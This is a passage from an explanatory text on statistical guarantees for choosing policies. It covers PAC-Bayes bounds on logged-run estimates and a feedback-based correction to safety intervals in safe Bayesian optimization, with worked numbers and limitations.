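Suppose there are n independent logged runs and each gives an unbiased estimate, between 0 and 1, of every policy's performance. Let Q be any distribution over policies, possibly chosen after seeing the data. In one common version, the following holds for every Q at once in at least a fraction 1 − δ of datasets:

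> true average under Q ≥ estimated average under Q − √( ( KL(Q, P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) )

KL(Q, P) measures how far Q departs from the prior P. If Q puts all its weight on one policy, KL(Q, P) equals ln(1/w), where w is that policy's prior weight. With 1,000 runs and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.069 for a policy with a prior weight of 1 in 10, 0.102 for 1 in a million and 0.118 for 1 in a billion. A poor prior makes the bound looser but never invalid. By comparison, Hoeffding's margin for a single policy fixed in advance is 0.039.

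The δ here is a failure rate over datasets, and the bound gives no posterior probability that the chosen policy is worse than the baseline. The bound also requires bounded estimates, so large importance weights widen the margin, as with Hoeffding's inequality. It is tighter when Q is spread over many similar policies, which keeps KL(Q, P) small, but the guarantee then applies to their average performance under Q. The hospital would have to draw a policy at random from Q, and it might draw one that is worse than the baseline.

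### Correcting safety intervals with feedback

Avery and colleagues used credible intervals for safety to decide which treatments a trial may test next. Safe Bayesian optimization, which searches for good solutions by trying them one at a time, usually gets such intervals from a Gaussian process and tries only solutions whose whole interval is above zero. SafeOpt, an established method, guarantees that with high probability it never tries an unsafe solution. The guarantee holds only if the user knows a numerical limit on how rough the safety function can be. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) point out in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* that users seldom know this limit, because the safety function is what they are trying to learn.

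Their method replaces the assumption with feedback. After each attempt, the algorithm observes whether the solution was safe and adjusts the width of its intervals. A simplified version of the rule keeps a caution level λ, starting at 0, and updates it after every attempt:

> new λ = λ + η ( v − α )

Here v is 1 if the attempt was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, α is the target rate of unsafe attempts, and η is a step size. A higher λ widens the intervals. Once λ reaches 1, the algorithm tries only solutions already known to be safe until λ drops below 1.

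Under this rule, λ can never exceed 1 + η(1 − α). Adding up the updates over T attempts gives

> share of unsafe attempts ≤ α + ( 1 + η(1 − α) ) / (ηT)

With α = 5%, η = 1 and 200 attempts, the limit is about 6%, and a slightly lower α would bring it down to 5%. The limit holds for any safety function and any Gaussian process model, but a poor model makes the algorithm conservative, so it may find only mediocre solutions.

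This guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's because it allows some unsafe attempts. It limits their share over the whole sequence but doesn't give a probability for any particular attempt. The rule counts violations without measuring their severity, so the unsafe attempts could be the most harmful ones. If the safety observations are noisy, Zhang and colleagues guarantee that the share stays below α with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over the noise, and the guarantee requires a known limit on how often large errors occur.

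The correction also requires a known safe solution and prompt feedback on whether each attempt was safe. The baseline can serve as the safe solution, but logged data give no feedback on a policy that nobody has used. The method is therefore better suited to a company that changes its recommendation policy every week than to a hospital that will not see the effects of a new treatment policy for years.
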